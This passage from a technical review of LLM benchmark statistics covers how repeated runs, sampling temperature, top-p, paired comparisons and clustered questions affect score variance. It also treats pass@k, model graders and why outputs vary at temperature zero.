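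ceiling = 1 + (within-question variance) / (between-question variance)

The ceiling is 3 when q is spread evenly. In their data, the ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, with a median of 1.34 over the 14 models they ran under consistent conditions. Unlimited repetition could therefore narrow the confidence interval by about 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model.

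The study also shows what happens when an evaluator treats repeated answers as if they came from separate questions. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, and the width of the 95% interval around that score depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Width of interval (points) |
|---|---|
| Treat all 495 answers as independent | 8.6 |
| Measure accuracy on these 99 problems | 4.1 |
| Measure accuracy on similar new problems | 18.2 |

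The first method gives intervals about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed problems and less than half as wide as they should be for new ones. Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking when they used intervals suited to new problems.

These results don't make repetition pointless. Without at least two runs, an evaluator can't estimate the within-question variance or the ceiling, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs for this purpose. Repetition also makes sense when good new problems are expensive. They calculate that the best number of runs is

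√[(within-question variance / between-question variance) × (cost of a problem / cost of an answer)]

On their benchmark, five runs would be best if writing and checking a new problem cost about 88 times as much as generating an answer.

The ceiling applies to this benchmark at these settings. A benchmark with more moderately difficult problems would have a higher ceiling. The low temperature probably reduced the ceiling too, but Zhou and colleagues used only one temperature, so they couldn't measure its effect.

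### Lowering the temperature to reduce variance

Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the score variance caused by random sampling, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower temperature. Miller argues that a lower temperature can turn variance that averaging would remove into variance that it can't remove, or can change the score itself.

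Miller's first example is a benchmark of true/false questions that the model answers with a single token. At T = 1, the model's probability q of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At T = 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so every q above 0.5 becomes 1 and every q below 0.5 becomes 0. The average score is still 50%. The within-question variance falls from 1/6 to 0, but the between-question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

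The change is gradual at temperatures between 0 and 1. At T = 0.5, for example, a q of 0.7 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The last two columns give the standard deviations in points for 30 questions.

| Temperature | Within-question variance | Between-question variance | Sampling of answers | Choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
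| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 9.1 |

The two variances add up to 0.25 at every temperature because the average score doesn't change. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the score from a single run look stable without making it a better estimate of performance on new questions. With several runs, the lower temperature is worse. Averaging 16 runs at T = 1 reduces the total standard deviation from 9.1 to 5.6 points, whereas 16 runs at T = 0 would all give the same marks and leave it at 9.1.

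In the second example, q is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, so the average score at T = 1 is 2/3. Three-quarters of the questions have a q above 0.5, so the score at T = 0 is 3/4. The between-question variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. (The paper prints p = 1/4 for the distribution at T = 0, but the mean it gives implies 3/4.) The T = 0 score is also a biased estimate of performance at T = 1 here, too high by more than eight points.

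In extreme cases, lowering the temperature removes the variance, but only by changing the score. If the probability q of a correct answer at T = 1 were between 0.6 and 1 on every true/false question, greedy decoding would score 100% with no variance of either kind. But if the values of q were spread evenly over that range, a user sampling at T = 1 would still get one question in five wrong on average.

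Wang compared pairs of models at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, which tests whether models can work out what short programs do. The total variance was similar at both temperatures, but its larger source shifted from the choice of questions at 0.2 to the sampling of answers at 0.8.

### Long answers and reasonable exceptions

Miller's rounding rule doesn't apply when a model works through steps before answering, because greedy decoding can miss the most probable final answer. A model might solve a problem 70% of the time at T = 1 by many different routes, yet fail every time at T = 0. Messing also points out this risk for long reasoning.

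Orly and colleagues found many questions like this. On some, the success probability was 1 at T = 0 and fell as the temperature rose. On others, it was 0 at T = 0, peaked at some positive temperature and then fell. The second group included easy questions on which a little randomness was enough for the model to avoid a wrong greedy answer. Counting the questions with q above 0.5 therefore cannot predict the greedy score.

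If the model gives the same answer to a question every time, whatever the answer's length, the probability q of a correct answer is 0 or 1 for each question, so all the variance is between questions and repeated runs can't reduce it. If the average score is m, that variance is m(1 − m), which is at least as large as the between-question variance at any other temperature that gives the same average. How much the average actually changes with temperature has to be measured, and some variation between runs remains even at temperature zero.

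There are still good reasons to use a low temperature. A developer whose product runs at T = 0.2 should test it at that temperature, because that is the behaviour users will see. A low temperature can also suit a quick check for whether a software update has broken anything, when the questions are fixed and the developer can run them only once, because fewer marks will change by chance. However, the check could miss problems that appear only at the temperature users experience.

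Sampling randomness can also enter a score when a model grades work by people or other models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined models that score student essays. At T = 0.7, sampling caused between 38% and 100% of the variation in repeated scores. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed noise and moved each judge's average score by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, so the judges' overall severity barely changed.

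More consistent grades are not necessarily more accurate. On three of four essay sets, the best judge in that study had errors at least as large as the typical disagreement between two trained human raters. The choice of judge can affect a score far more than the judge's temperature. When Messing had three models judge 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and temperature had a negligible effect.

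### Comparing two models

Most evaluations compare models, and an evaluator can do this more precisely by giving both models the same questions. The paired method subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences. If both models find the same questions hard, much of the between-question variance cancels out:

variance of the difference = [variance of A's marks + variance of B's marks − 2 × covariance] / N

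The covariance measures how far the two sets of marks rise and fall together. In Miller's example, each model's values of q are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation between them is 0.5, and the evaluator knows every q exactly. Without pairing, the variance before dividing by N is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The covariance is 1/24, so pairing reduces the variance to 1/12, which is half as much. (The paper prints 1/9 and a reduction of one-third, which doesn't match its own formula.)

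Pairing doesn't cancel the randomness in sampling, because the two models' draws are independent. With one answer per question, sampling adds 1/6 to the variance for each model, or 1/3 for both, which is four times the 1/12 that remains from the choice of questions. For a single model, sampling added only twice as much variance as the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question therefore helps more in a paired comparison than in measuring one model.

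Wang favors repetition much more strongly than Zhou and colleagues do because repetition can narrow the interval for the difference between two models more than the interval for either model's own score. Suppose two models both have the variances measured for GPT-4.1, and the correlation between their values of q is 0.9. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for each model's own score by about 12% and the interval for the difference between them by about 49%.

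Wang found that sampling usually contributed more than the choice of questions in paired comparisons, especially at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. For HumanEval and a model that scores about 50%, Wang estimates the smallest difference that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

| Method | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 |
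| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 |

Readers of published scores can rarely do a paired analysis, because they don't have the marks on each question. Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, is that with one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is roughly √[m(1 − m)/N], where m is the average score and N is the number of questions. For two models that score about 50% on 500 questions, this gives 2.2 points, so a difference of less than about 4.4 points could easily be chance.

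Miller also gives a formula for planning a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

N = 7.85 × (paired between-question variance + within-question variance of A / K + within-question variance of B / K) / d²

With the variances from Miller's example, the formula requires about 3,630 questions to detect a difference of 3 points if each model answers each question once, about 1,020 if it answers ten times, and about 730 even with unlimited answers. Using ten answers per question reduces the number of questions but takes nearly three times as many total calls to each model, so it is worthwhile mainly when questions are scarce.

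A significant difference in average scores doesn't always mean that one model is more capable. Wang imagines two models with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 on every question. If each could answer many times and submit its most common answer, both would score close to 100%. Lowering the temperature can raise a model's score in a similar way, by making it give its most likely answer more often without enabling it to solve anything new.

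### Questions and turns that belong together

All the formulas so far assume that questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for example by including several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Clustered standard errors allow for the similarity within clusters:

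clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) × sum over pairs of (mark − average) × (other mark − average)

The sum includes every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If the marks in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. Miller applied this to the results of Anthropic models on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error about tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it nearly doubled.

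The same problem arises when an evaluator marks every turn of a conversation. Because an early mistake can spoil later replies, turns in one conversation tend to succeed or fail together. If every cluster has c members and the correlation between any two marks in a cluster is r, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (c − 1) × r

Suppose an evaluator scores 800 turns in 100 conversations of 8 turns each, and scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, so the 800 turns carry as much information as 800/3.1, or about 258, independent ones. Ignoring the clustering would make the reported standard error too small by a factor of about 1.8.

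Shorter conversations would make better use of the same 800 turns, since 200 conversations of 4 turns would be worth about 421 independent turns. Lengthening the original 100 conversations would help little, because they could never be worth more than 100/0.3, or about 333 independent turns. The simple formula assumes that all pairs of turns in a conversation are equally correlated, which is unlikely if a mistake mainly affects the next few replies. Clustered standard errors don't need this assumption, because they are calculated from the marks themselves.

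Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. In the study of code problems, the median correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.74. With five attempts per problem, the design effect is about 4, so the interval that ignored clustering was about half as wide as it should have been for estimating performance on new problems.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of grade-school mathematics problems from templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

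The correlation was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks from 12 code repositories. Two tasks from the same repository had a correlation of about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

Clustered methods also need enough clusters. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole repositories, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository cannot show how repositories differ. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors were too small on small benchmarks. To correct for this, Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results with more clusters and widens the interval to match. This worked well for average scores but less well for pass@16, where intervals based on ten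 templates contained the true value only 76% of the time.

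## What happens to scores when temperature and top-p are changed

Changing the temperature can change a model's average score, how much the score varies between runs, or both. An experimenter can't separate these effects with a single run at each temperature, and has to sample every question many times at every setting.

Orly and colleagues tested four open models: two sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 and 8 billion parameters), GPT-OSS 20B and Mistral 7B Instruct. They used three benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what one character in a story thinks another believes). They sampled each question at 16 to 38 temperatures from 0.075 to 4.2, typically 1,500 times at each, for at least 24,000 answers per question. With 1,500 answers, the standard error of an estimated success probability q near 0.5 is only 1.3 percentage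 points, so they could plot q against temperature for single questions.

### Two shapes of curve

In nearly all the curves, q either starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises, or starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls.

The curve has only two shapes because of its values at the two ends. Ignoring hardware effects, the model either always succeeds or always fails at T = 0, so q starts at 1 or 0, and it is close to 0 at very high temperatures. If the curve has only one peak, it can only fall when it starts at 1, and it must rise before falling when it starts at 0. Orly and colleagues observed a single peak, with few exceptions, but did not prove that there must be one. They inferred the values at T = 0, since the lowest temperature they sampled was 0.075.

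Because some questions get harder as the temperature rises while others get easier, the average can stay flat even when the model's behaviour changes a great deal. Suppose that a benchmark has 60 questions with the first shape and 40 with the second:

| Temperature | q on the 60 questions | q on the 40 questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 0 |
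| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 60% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 60% | 4.2 |

At T = 1, the model fails 20% of the time on questions that greedy decoding always gets right and succeeds 30% of the time on questions that greedy decoding always gets wrong. These changes offset each other, so temperature appears to make no difference to the average score.

The effect of temperature also depends on the mix of questions. With 80 questions of the first kind and 20 of the second, the same curves would give a score of 80% at T = 0 and 70% at T = 1. With 40 and 60, the score would rise from 40% to 50%. Two studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions about temperature because one used an easier benchmark.

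### Earlier comparisons with greedy decoding

Earlier studies mostly compared average scores. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze, 2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice problems from standard benchmarks, using five prompt styles and temperatures from 0 to 1.6. Between 0 and 1, temperature had no statistically significant effect on scores, and this held across models, prompts and subjects.

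*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in which models choose between two options, compared T = 0 with vendor-recommended temperatures and found no significant difference for any of eleven models. *TFRBench* (2026) found that forecast errors on solar data were stable across temperatures and lowest at T = 0. However, that test included only cases where the forecast was already reasonably accurate, so it could have missed failures caused by high temperature.

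Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found larger effects. They compared greedy decoding with the average of many runs at the baseline settings, T = 1 and top-p = 1. Each cell in the table gives the greedy score followed by the sampled average:

| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 → 82.4 | 47.8 → 50.7 | 64.4 → 61.7 |
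| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.5 → 83.8 | 67.6 → 64.4 | 83.5 → 72.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 → 84.1 | 58.5 → 31.8 | 67.7 → 48.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 49.6 → 50.1 | 26.8 → 29.2 | 18.2 → 19.1 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most benchmarks, by a little on multiple choice and by a lot on programming. Song and colleagues attribute the stable multiple-choice scores to the small number of possible answers. Many lines of reasoning can end in the same letter, but in a program, one wrong token can cause the tests to fail. The exception was AlpacaEval 2, where sampling scored slightly higher. Its open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so an unusual choice of words lowers the score less.

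The decoding rule could also change which model scored higher. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B beat Yi-1.5-9B 58.5% to 55.5% with greedy decoding but lost 31.8% to 36.4% with sampling. Giving both models the same settings makes such a comparison fair, but the result may hold only for those settings.

Larger models lost a smaller share of their greedy score when sampled. On GSM8K, the sampled score was 45% of the greedy score for Qwen2-0.5B, 58% for Qwen2-1.5B and 86% for Qwen2-7B. These models are now old and weak, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to how much a current model would lose.

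### Long answers and high temperatures

Song and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B at T = 1.5, where it solved almost no mathematics or programming problems but still did fairly well on open-ended requests.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) showed that models differ greatly in how much their scores drop at high temperatures. The study tested thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. When the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

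At the higher temperature, the six fragile models more often failed to give any answer, because they hit the token limit or never stated a choice. The share of such responses rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, but the models didn't give more wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 checked a sample of the responses without being told which model or temperature had produced them. For Llama-3.1-8B, it classed every sampled response that hit the limit at T = 1.3 as degenerate text, and every one that hit the limit at T = 0.7 as coherent reasoning that was cut off.

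Longer answers, which involve more draws, were more vulnerable. The median answer was 398 tokens on MMLU-Pro and 212 on GSM8K, and only two models had large score drops on GSM8K.

Post-training also affected how many points models lost. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B start from the same base model, but Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. Newer models weren't always less fragile, since Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, was among the six fragile models. An evaluator can spot a fragile model without an answer key by comparing how many responses hit the token limit or lack a properly formatted answer at T = 0.7 and T = 1.3.

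At T = 1, twelve of the thirteen models kept the accuracy they had at 0.7, while Llama-3.1-8B lost about 8 points on MMLU-Pro. For most of these models, the baseline settings were safe, but raising the temperature by a further 0.3 was risky.

The study used only 50 questions per benchmark, and the 50 from MMLU-Pro were all about business. Llama-3.1-8B's large drop recurred on a second set of questions from all 14 subject categories. Llama-3.2-3B also collapsed when La Rosa ran it at full precision with different software, so neither the compressed weights nor the original software had caused the problem.

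### Reasoning models

The case for greedy decoding is weaker for reasoning models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine of them, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 competition problems) and MATH-500. They raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept top-p at 0.9. Scores were generally better at higher temperatures, and changing the temperature moved a model's average by up to 15 points.

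Part of that movement is chance, even though each average on the two small benchmarks came from ten runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, an average of ten has a standard error of about 1.6. Eleven such averages would typically span about 5 points even if temperature had no effect. Chance could therefore explain a swing of 5 points, but not one of 15.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature for each model and comparing models at their best settings. An evaluator who does this should tune on questions that don't count towards the final score. Otherwise, in the example above, picking the best of eleven equally good temperatures would overstate the score by about 2.5 points on average.

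Repetition is one reason why greedy decoding can hurt a reasoning model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this in versions of Qwen3 compressed to 2 bits per weight. For the 32-billion-parameter model, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 had these effects:

| Measure | T = 0 | T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| Answers with a detected loop | 28.8% | 18.0% |
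| Answers that reached the token limit | 26.2% | 13.2% |
| Average length in tokens | 10,248 | 7,325 |

The share of answers that reached the limit fell by 13 points, but accuracy rose by only 4.4 points, so escaping a loop didn't usually lead to a net gain in correct answers. In the 8-billion-parameter version, almost every answer looped or reached the limit at both temperatures, and accuracy stayed near 16–17%. Such extreme compression damages a model, so a model without it would probably loop less.

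Reasoning models can still score lower at high temperatures. La Rosa ran most tests with reasoning mode off, but in a check with it on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on 25 MMLU-Pro questions, too few to estimate the loss with any precision.

Outside researchers can't measure the effect of temperature on many commercial models' scores. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family don't support the temperature setting and that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it but ignores it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also lacks the setting. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from small open models, and it may not apply to the strongest systems.

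### The spread between runs

On small benchmarks, scores can vary as much between runs at a single setting as they do when the setting is changed. Hochlehnert and colleagues found the variation of up to 15 points mentioned earlier by running each model 20 times at T = 0.8 and top-p = 0.9. In a later set of ten runs per model, with settings tuned for each model, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was 4.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and 7.7 for Open-RS2, a further-trained version of that model.

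They recommend at least ten runs for benchmarks of this size. Averaging ten runs would reduce a standard deviation of 4.8 points to about 1.5. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) used 50 runs on AIME 2025, found high variance for every model, and warned that even two sets of five runs can look different. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the averages of two such sets will differ by more than 6 points about one time in twenty.

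Scores on larger benchmarks vary less between runs. In Song and colleagues' experiments at T = 1, the standard deviation was 0.3 to 0.7 points on MMLU-Redux, which has 3,000 questions, and 2.5 to 4.9 points on HumanEval, which has 164. Having fewer questions would by itself make HumanEval's standard deviation about four times as large, so the type of task explains only part of the difference. One model's best and worst HumanEval runs differed by 27.5 points, but that was over 128 runs, where a gap of about five standard deviations is normal.

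Some of the standard deviations reported for HumanEval are too large to come from independent sampling alone. Yi-1.5-9B averaged 36.4%. With 164 independent answers, the standard deviation at that average can't exceed 3.8 points, but the reported value is 4.9. Either something else varied between runs, or the answers within a run were not independent.

A higher temperature usually increases the spread. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw less stable scores at higher temperatures, as the example of 100 questions suggests. The spread doesn't keep growing, because a model that fails nearly every question also gets consistent scores, so a small spread isn't evidence that a temperature suits the model. In one of La Rosa's tests, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 38.0% on MMLU-Pro at T = 0.7 and 5.3% at T = 1.3. With 50 questions, the largest possible standard deviation from sampling is 6.9 points for the higher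 average and 3.2 points for the lower one.

Song and colleagues found that further training of Llama-3-8B on human preferences also reduced the standard deviation of its scores on several benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval, though some training methods lowered the average score on MMLU-Redux. They found no consistent relationship between a model's size and the spread of its scores.

### Changing top-p alone

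Few experiments vary top-p while holding everything else fixed, and work from 2026 has added little. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied top-p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 at T = 0.8. Higher values generally gave better scores without making them less stable, and the choice of top-p changed a model's average by up to 8 points. A top-p close to 0 keeps only the most probable token, so the low end of this range is nearly the same as greedy decoding. The differences may reflect the weakness of greedy decoding in these models more than the effect of choosing between, say, 0.9 and 1. An 8-point difference is also not far above what chance would produce on a benchmark of 30 questions.

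The best recent evidence comes from La Rosa, who compared plain sampling with four truncation rules: top-p at 0.95, top-k, min-p and top-nσ (which keeps tokens whose logits are close enough to the highest one). On six models that tolerated high temperatures, no rule clearly improved on plain sampling at T = 0.7 or T = 1. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, which could easily be chance. But the samples were small, so a true gain of up to 9 points is still possible in the most favourable case.

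Truncation helped only when the temperature was high enough to damage the answers. La Rosa tested four truncation rules on four fragile models at T = 1.3, and all four rules raised the models' scores, by as much as 21 points among the three newer models. For each model and benchmark, the best rule brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. La Rosa picked the best rule after seeing the results, so a rule chosen in advance would recover less. Lowering the temperature would have avoided most of the loss.

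La Rosa then raised the temperature to 2.0 for three models, including two that had held up at 1.3. Without truncation, the accuracy of all three eventually fell below half of what it was at T = 0.7. A top-p of 0.95 delayed that drop in only half of the combinations of model and benchmark. *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that accuracy with top-p and min-p fell sharply as the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2.0, and fell faster on GSM8K than on GPQA. If the software applies temperature first, top-p keeps more tokens as the temperature rises, so it offers less protection at the high temperatures where accuracy falls.

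Applying top-p or min-p before temperature made little difference at ordinary settings. It changed accuracy by at most 4 points at T = 0.7 and T = 1 on the seven models in La Rosa's main experiment.

These results cover one top-p value below 1, two benchmarks and models of at most 12 billion parameters. They give no reason to expect a top-p of 0.95 to raise the score of a model that works well at T = 1. They also don't show how that setting affects the spread between runs, or what a stricter value such as 0.8 would do.

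### Models that grade or review

When a model is the grader, its temperature affects other models' scores or, in education, students' marks. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. They measured its error as the average difference from the human mark, as a share of the marks available:

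| What the grader received | Range of average error across the three temperatures |
|---|---|
| No reference solution | 0.185–0.197 |
| The correct solution | 0.110–0.112 |
| A deliberately false solution | 0.358–0.369 |

Temperature had little effect on the error, but the reference solution had a large one. Raising the temperature did not make the marks less consistent either. Over five runs, 89–93% of answers received the same mark every time at T = 0, compared with 91–97% at the two higher temperatures. Most of these questions were worth only one or two marks, so the grader probably put almost all of its probability on a single mark. If one mark has a probability of 0.999, five draws at T = 1 will all agree 99.5% of the time.

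Essays were much less consistent. Yeadon and colleagues had the same model mark 60 scripts, each containing five short essays, six times at T = 0. No script received the same total every time. The totals had a standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and some scripts' totals varied by as much as 15 marks. The study didn't test essays at other temperatures, so its finding that temperature is harmless applies only to the structured questions. In the earlier study of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters*, sampling at T = 0.7 was a major source of variation.

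The essay marks also had a more basic problem, which reducing the grader's randomness wouldn't solve. The model ranked the essays in much the same order each time, with a correlation of about 0.85 between runs, but that order had almost no relation to the human ranking. The human markers also barely agreed with one another, so it was unclear which ranking was right.

Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, tested models on reviewing engineering requirements, the written statements of what a system must do. GPT-5.4 checked 13 requirements against nine quality criteria, with 100 runs at each of five temperatures. The table compares its answers with those of human experts:

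| Temperature | Median share of real problems found | Median F1 | Standard deviation of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

F1 combines the share of real problems found with the share of reported problems that are real. Neither its median nor its spread showed a trend with temperature, and the spread was as large at T = 0 as at T = 1. Shefa and colleagues conclude that adjusting the temperature does not reliably make such reviews better or more stable.

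A simpler explanation is that the temperature setting may never have been applied. Shefa and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. *Wrong and More Confident* reports that OpenAI rejects a direct request that sets a temperature for a GPT-5 model, but that OpenRouter accepts one and returns a normal answer while the model still uses its default temperature. If that happened here, all 500 runs used the same temperature, and the flat result is not evidence about temperature's effect. Shefa and colleagues state that they chose GPT-5.4 because it supported temperature changes, so it is unclear whether the setting was ignored. A researcher can check by sending the same prompt repeatedly at the lowest and highest settings and comparing how varied the answers are.

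### Several attempts at each question

The best temperature also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Under pass@k, one correct answer among k attempts is enough, so variety is useful even if it makes each attempt less reliable. In the example of 100 questions, the average score for a single attempt was 60% at all three temperatures. With ten attempts, the results are very different:

| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
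|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 92% |
| 1 | 60% | 99% |

At T = 0, every attempt is the same, so extra attempts add nothing. In ten attempts at T = 1, the model almost always solves a question with a q of 0.8 at least once, and it usually does so for a question with a q of 0.3. With ten attempts, the higher temperature therefore lowers the score very little on the easier questions and raises it a lot on the harder ones.

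Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with Codex. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* describes temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0 as common in work that reports pass@k.

Orly and colleagues explain the pattern by measuring how hard each question is. They define hardness as

H = −1 / ln(1 − q)

where q is the success probability at the best temperature for that question. H is the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of at least one success. If q is 0.01, for example, H is about 99.5. Questions that greedy decoding solves have a hardness close to zero, because one attempt at a very low temperature is nearly certain to succeed. The hard questions are all ones that greedy decoding gets wrong, so the model can solve them only at a positive temperature.

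For a given number of attempts K, the questions that matter most are those with a hardness near K. Much easier questions are solved at almost any reasonable temperature, and much harder ones are rarely solved at all. Orly and colleagues show that the value of an extra attempt at a question, compared with its value when H = K, is

(K/H) × exp(1 − K/H)

A question ten times as hard as K has a value of about 0.25 on this scale, and one ten times as easy, about 0.001. As K grows, easy questions stop affecting the choice of temperature and harder ones determine it. This raises the best temperature above zero, but only up to a point, because a high enough temperature makes every question harder.

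Splitting the attempts at a question across several temperatures can be worse than making them all at one temperature. Suppose that two questions each have a peak q of 0.02, but at different temperatures, and that both have a q of 0.012 at a temperature in between. With 100 attempts at the middle temperature, the model has a 70% chance of solving each question. With 50 attempts at each of the two peak temperatures, the chance is 64% if each question is solvable only at its own peak. In this simplified case, splitting the attempts is better only if the peak q is more than twice the q at the middle temperature.

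In Orly and colleagues' experiments, the best possible mix of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature for each K. Wu and colleagues' simpler method, which spreads attempts evenly across a range of temperatures, did slightly worse than a well-chosen single temperature but needs no tuning.

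The chosen temperatures also worked well on benchmarks with a different mix of difficulty. Orly and colleagues tuned temperatures on heavily distorted versions of a benchmark and tested them on the original. Even with the most severe distortions, about 90% of the chosen temperatures reduced performance by less than 10%.

An evaluator who wants to report both pass@1 and pass@100 can therefore calculate them from one set of answers or use a separate temperature for each. Using one set takes less compute and describes the model at a single setting, but that setting is unlikely to be the best for both scores. Using separate temperatures shows the model's best performance on each score, but the difference between the scores then reflects the change in temperature as well as the extra attempts.

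## Why repeated runs differ even at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same question at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws. When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics essays six times at temperature zero, no script received the same total every time. Much of this variation comes from the arithmetic that produces the logits, because its result can depend on what else the server is doing.

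### Sums that depend on their order

Computers do this arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

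Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each result rounds back down. FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits, gives the same total in both orders here, although other sums can still differ slightly.

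Each logit depends on many sums, often with thousands of terms. Even a short sum can have many possible results, depending on the order in which its terms are added. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

### How a server's batches change the order

A server groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them at once, which uses the hardware much more efficiently. Small programs called kernels carry out each operation, such as multiplying two matrices. With a large batch, every core of the graphics processor (GPU) can work on complete sums for different requests. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts. One core might compute ((a + b) + c) + d, while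 two cores would compute (a + b) + (c + d). Rounding can make these results differ, so the same request can get slightly different logits in a small batch and in a large one.

Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero. When it multiplied a single row on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the kernels that generate text rarely add numbers in order of arrival. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

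If a server received the same requests in the same batches, it would give the same answers again. Users of a shared service can't arrange this, because the batches depend on what other people send.

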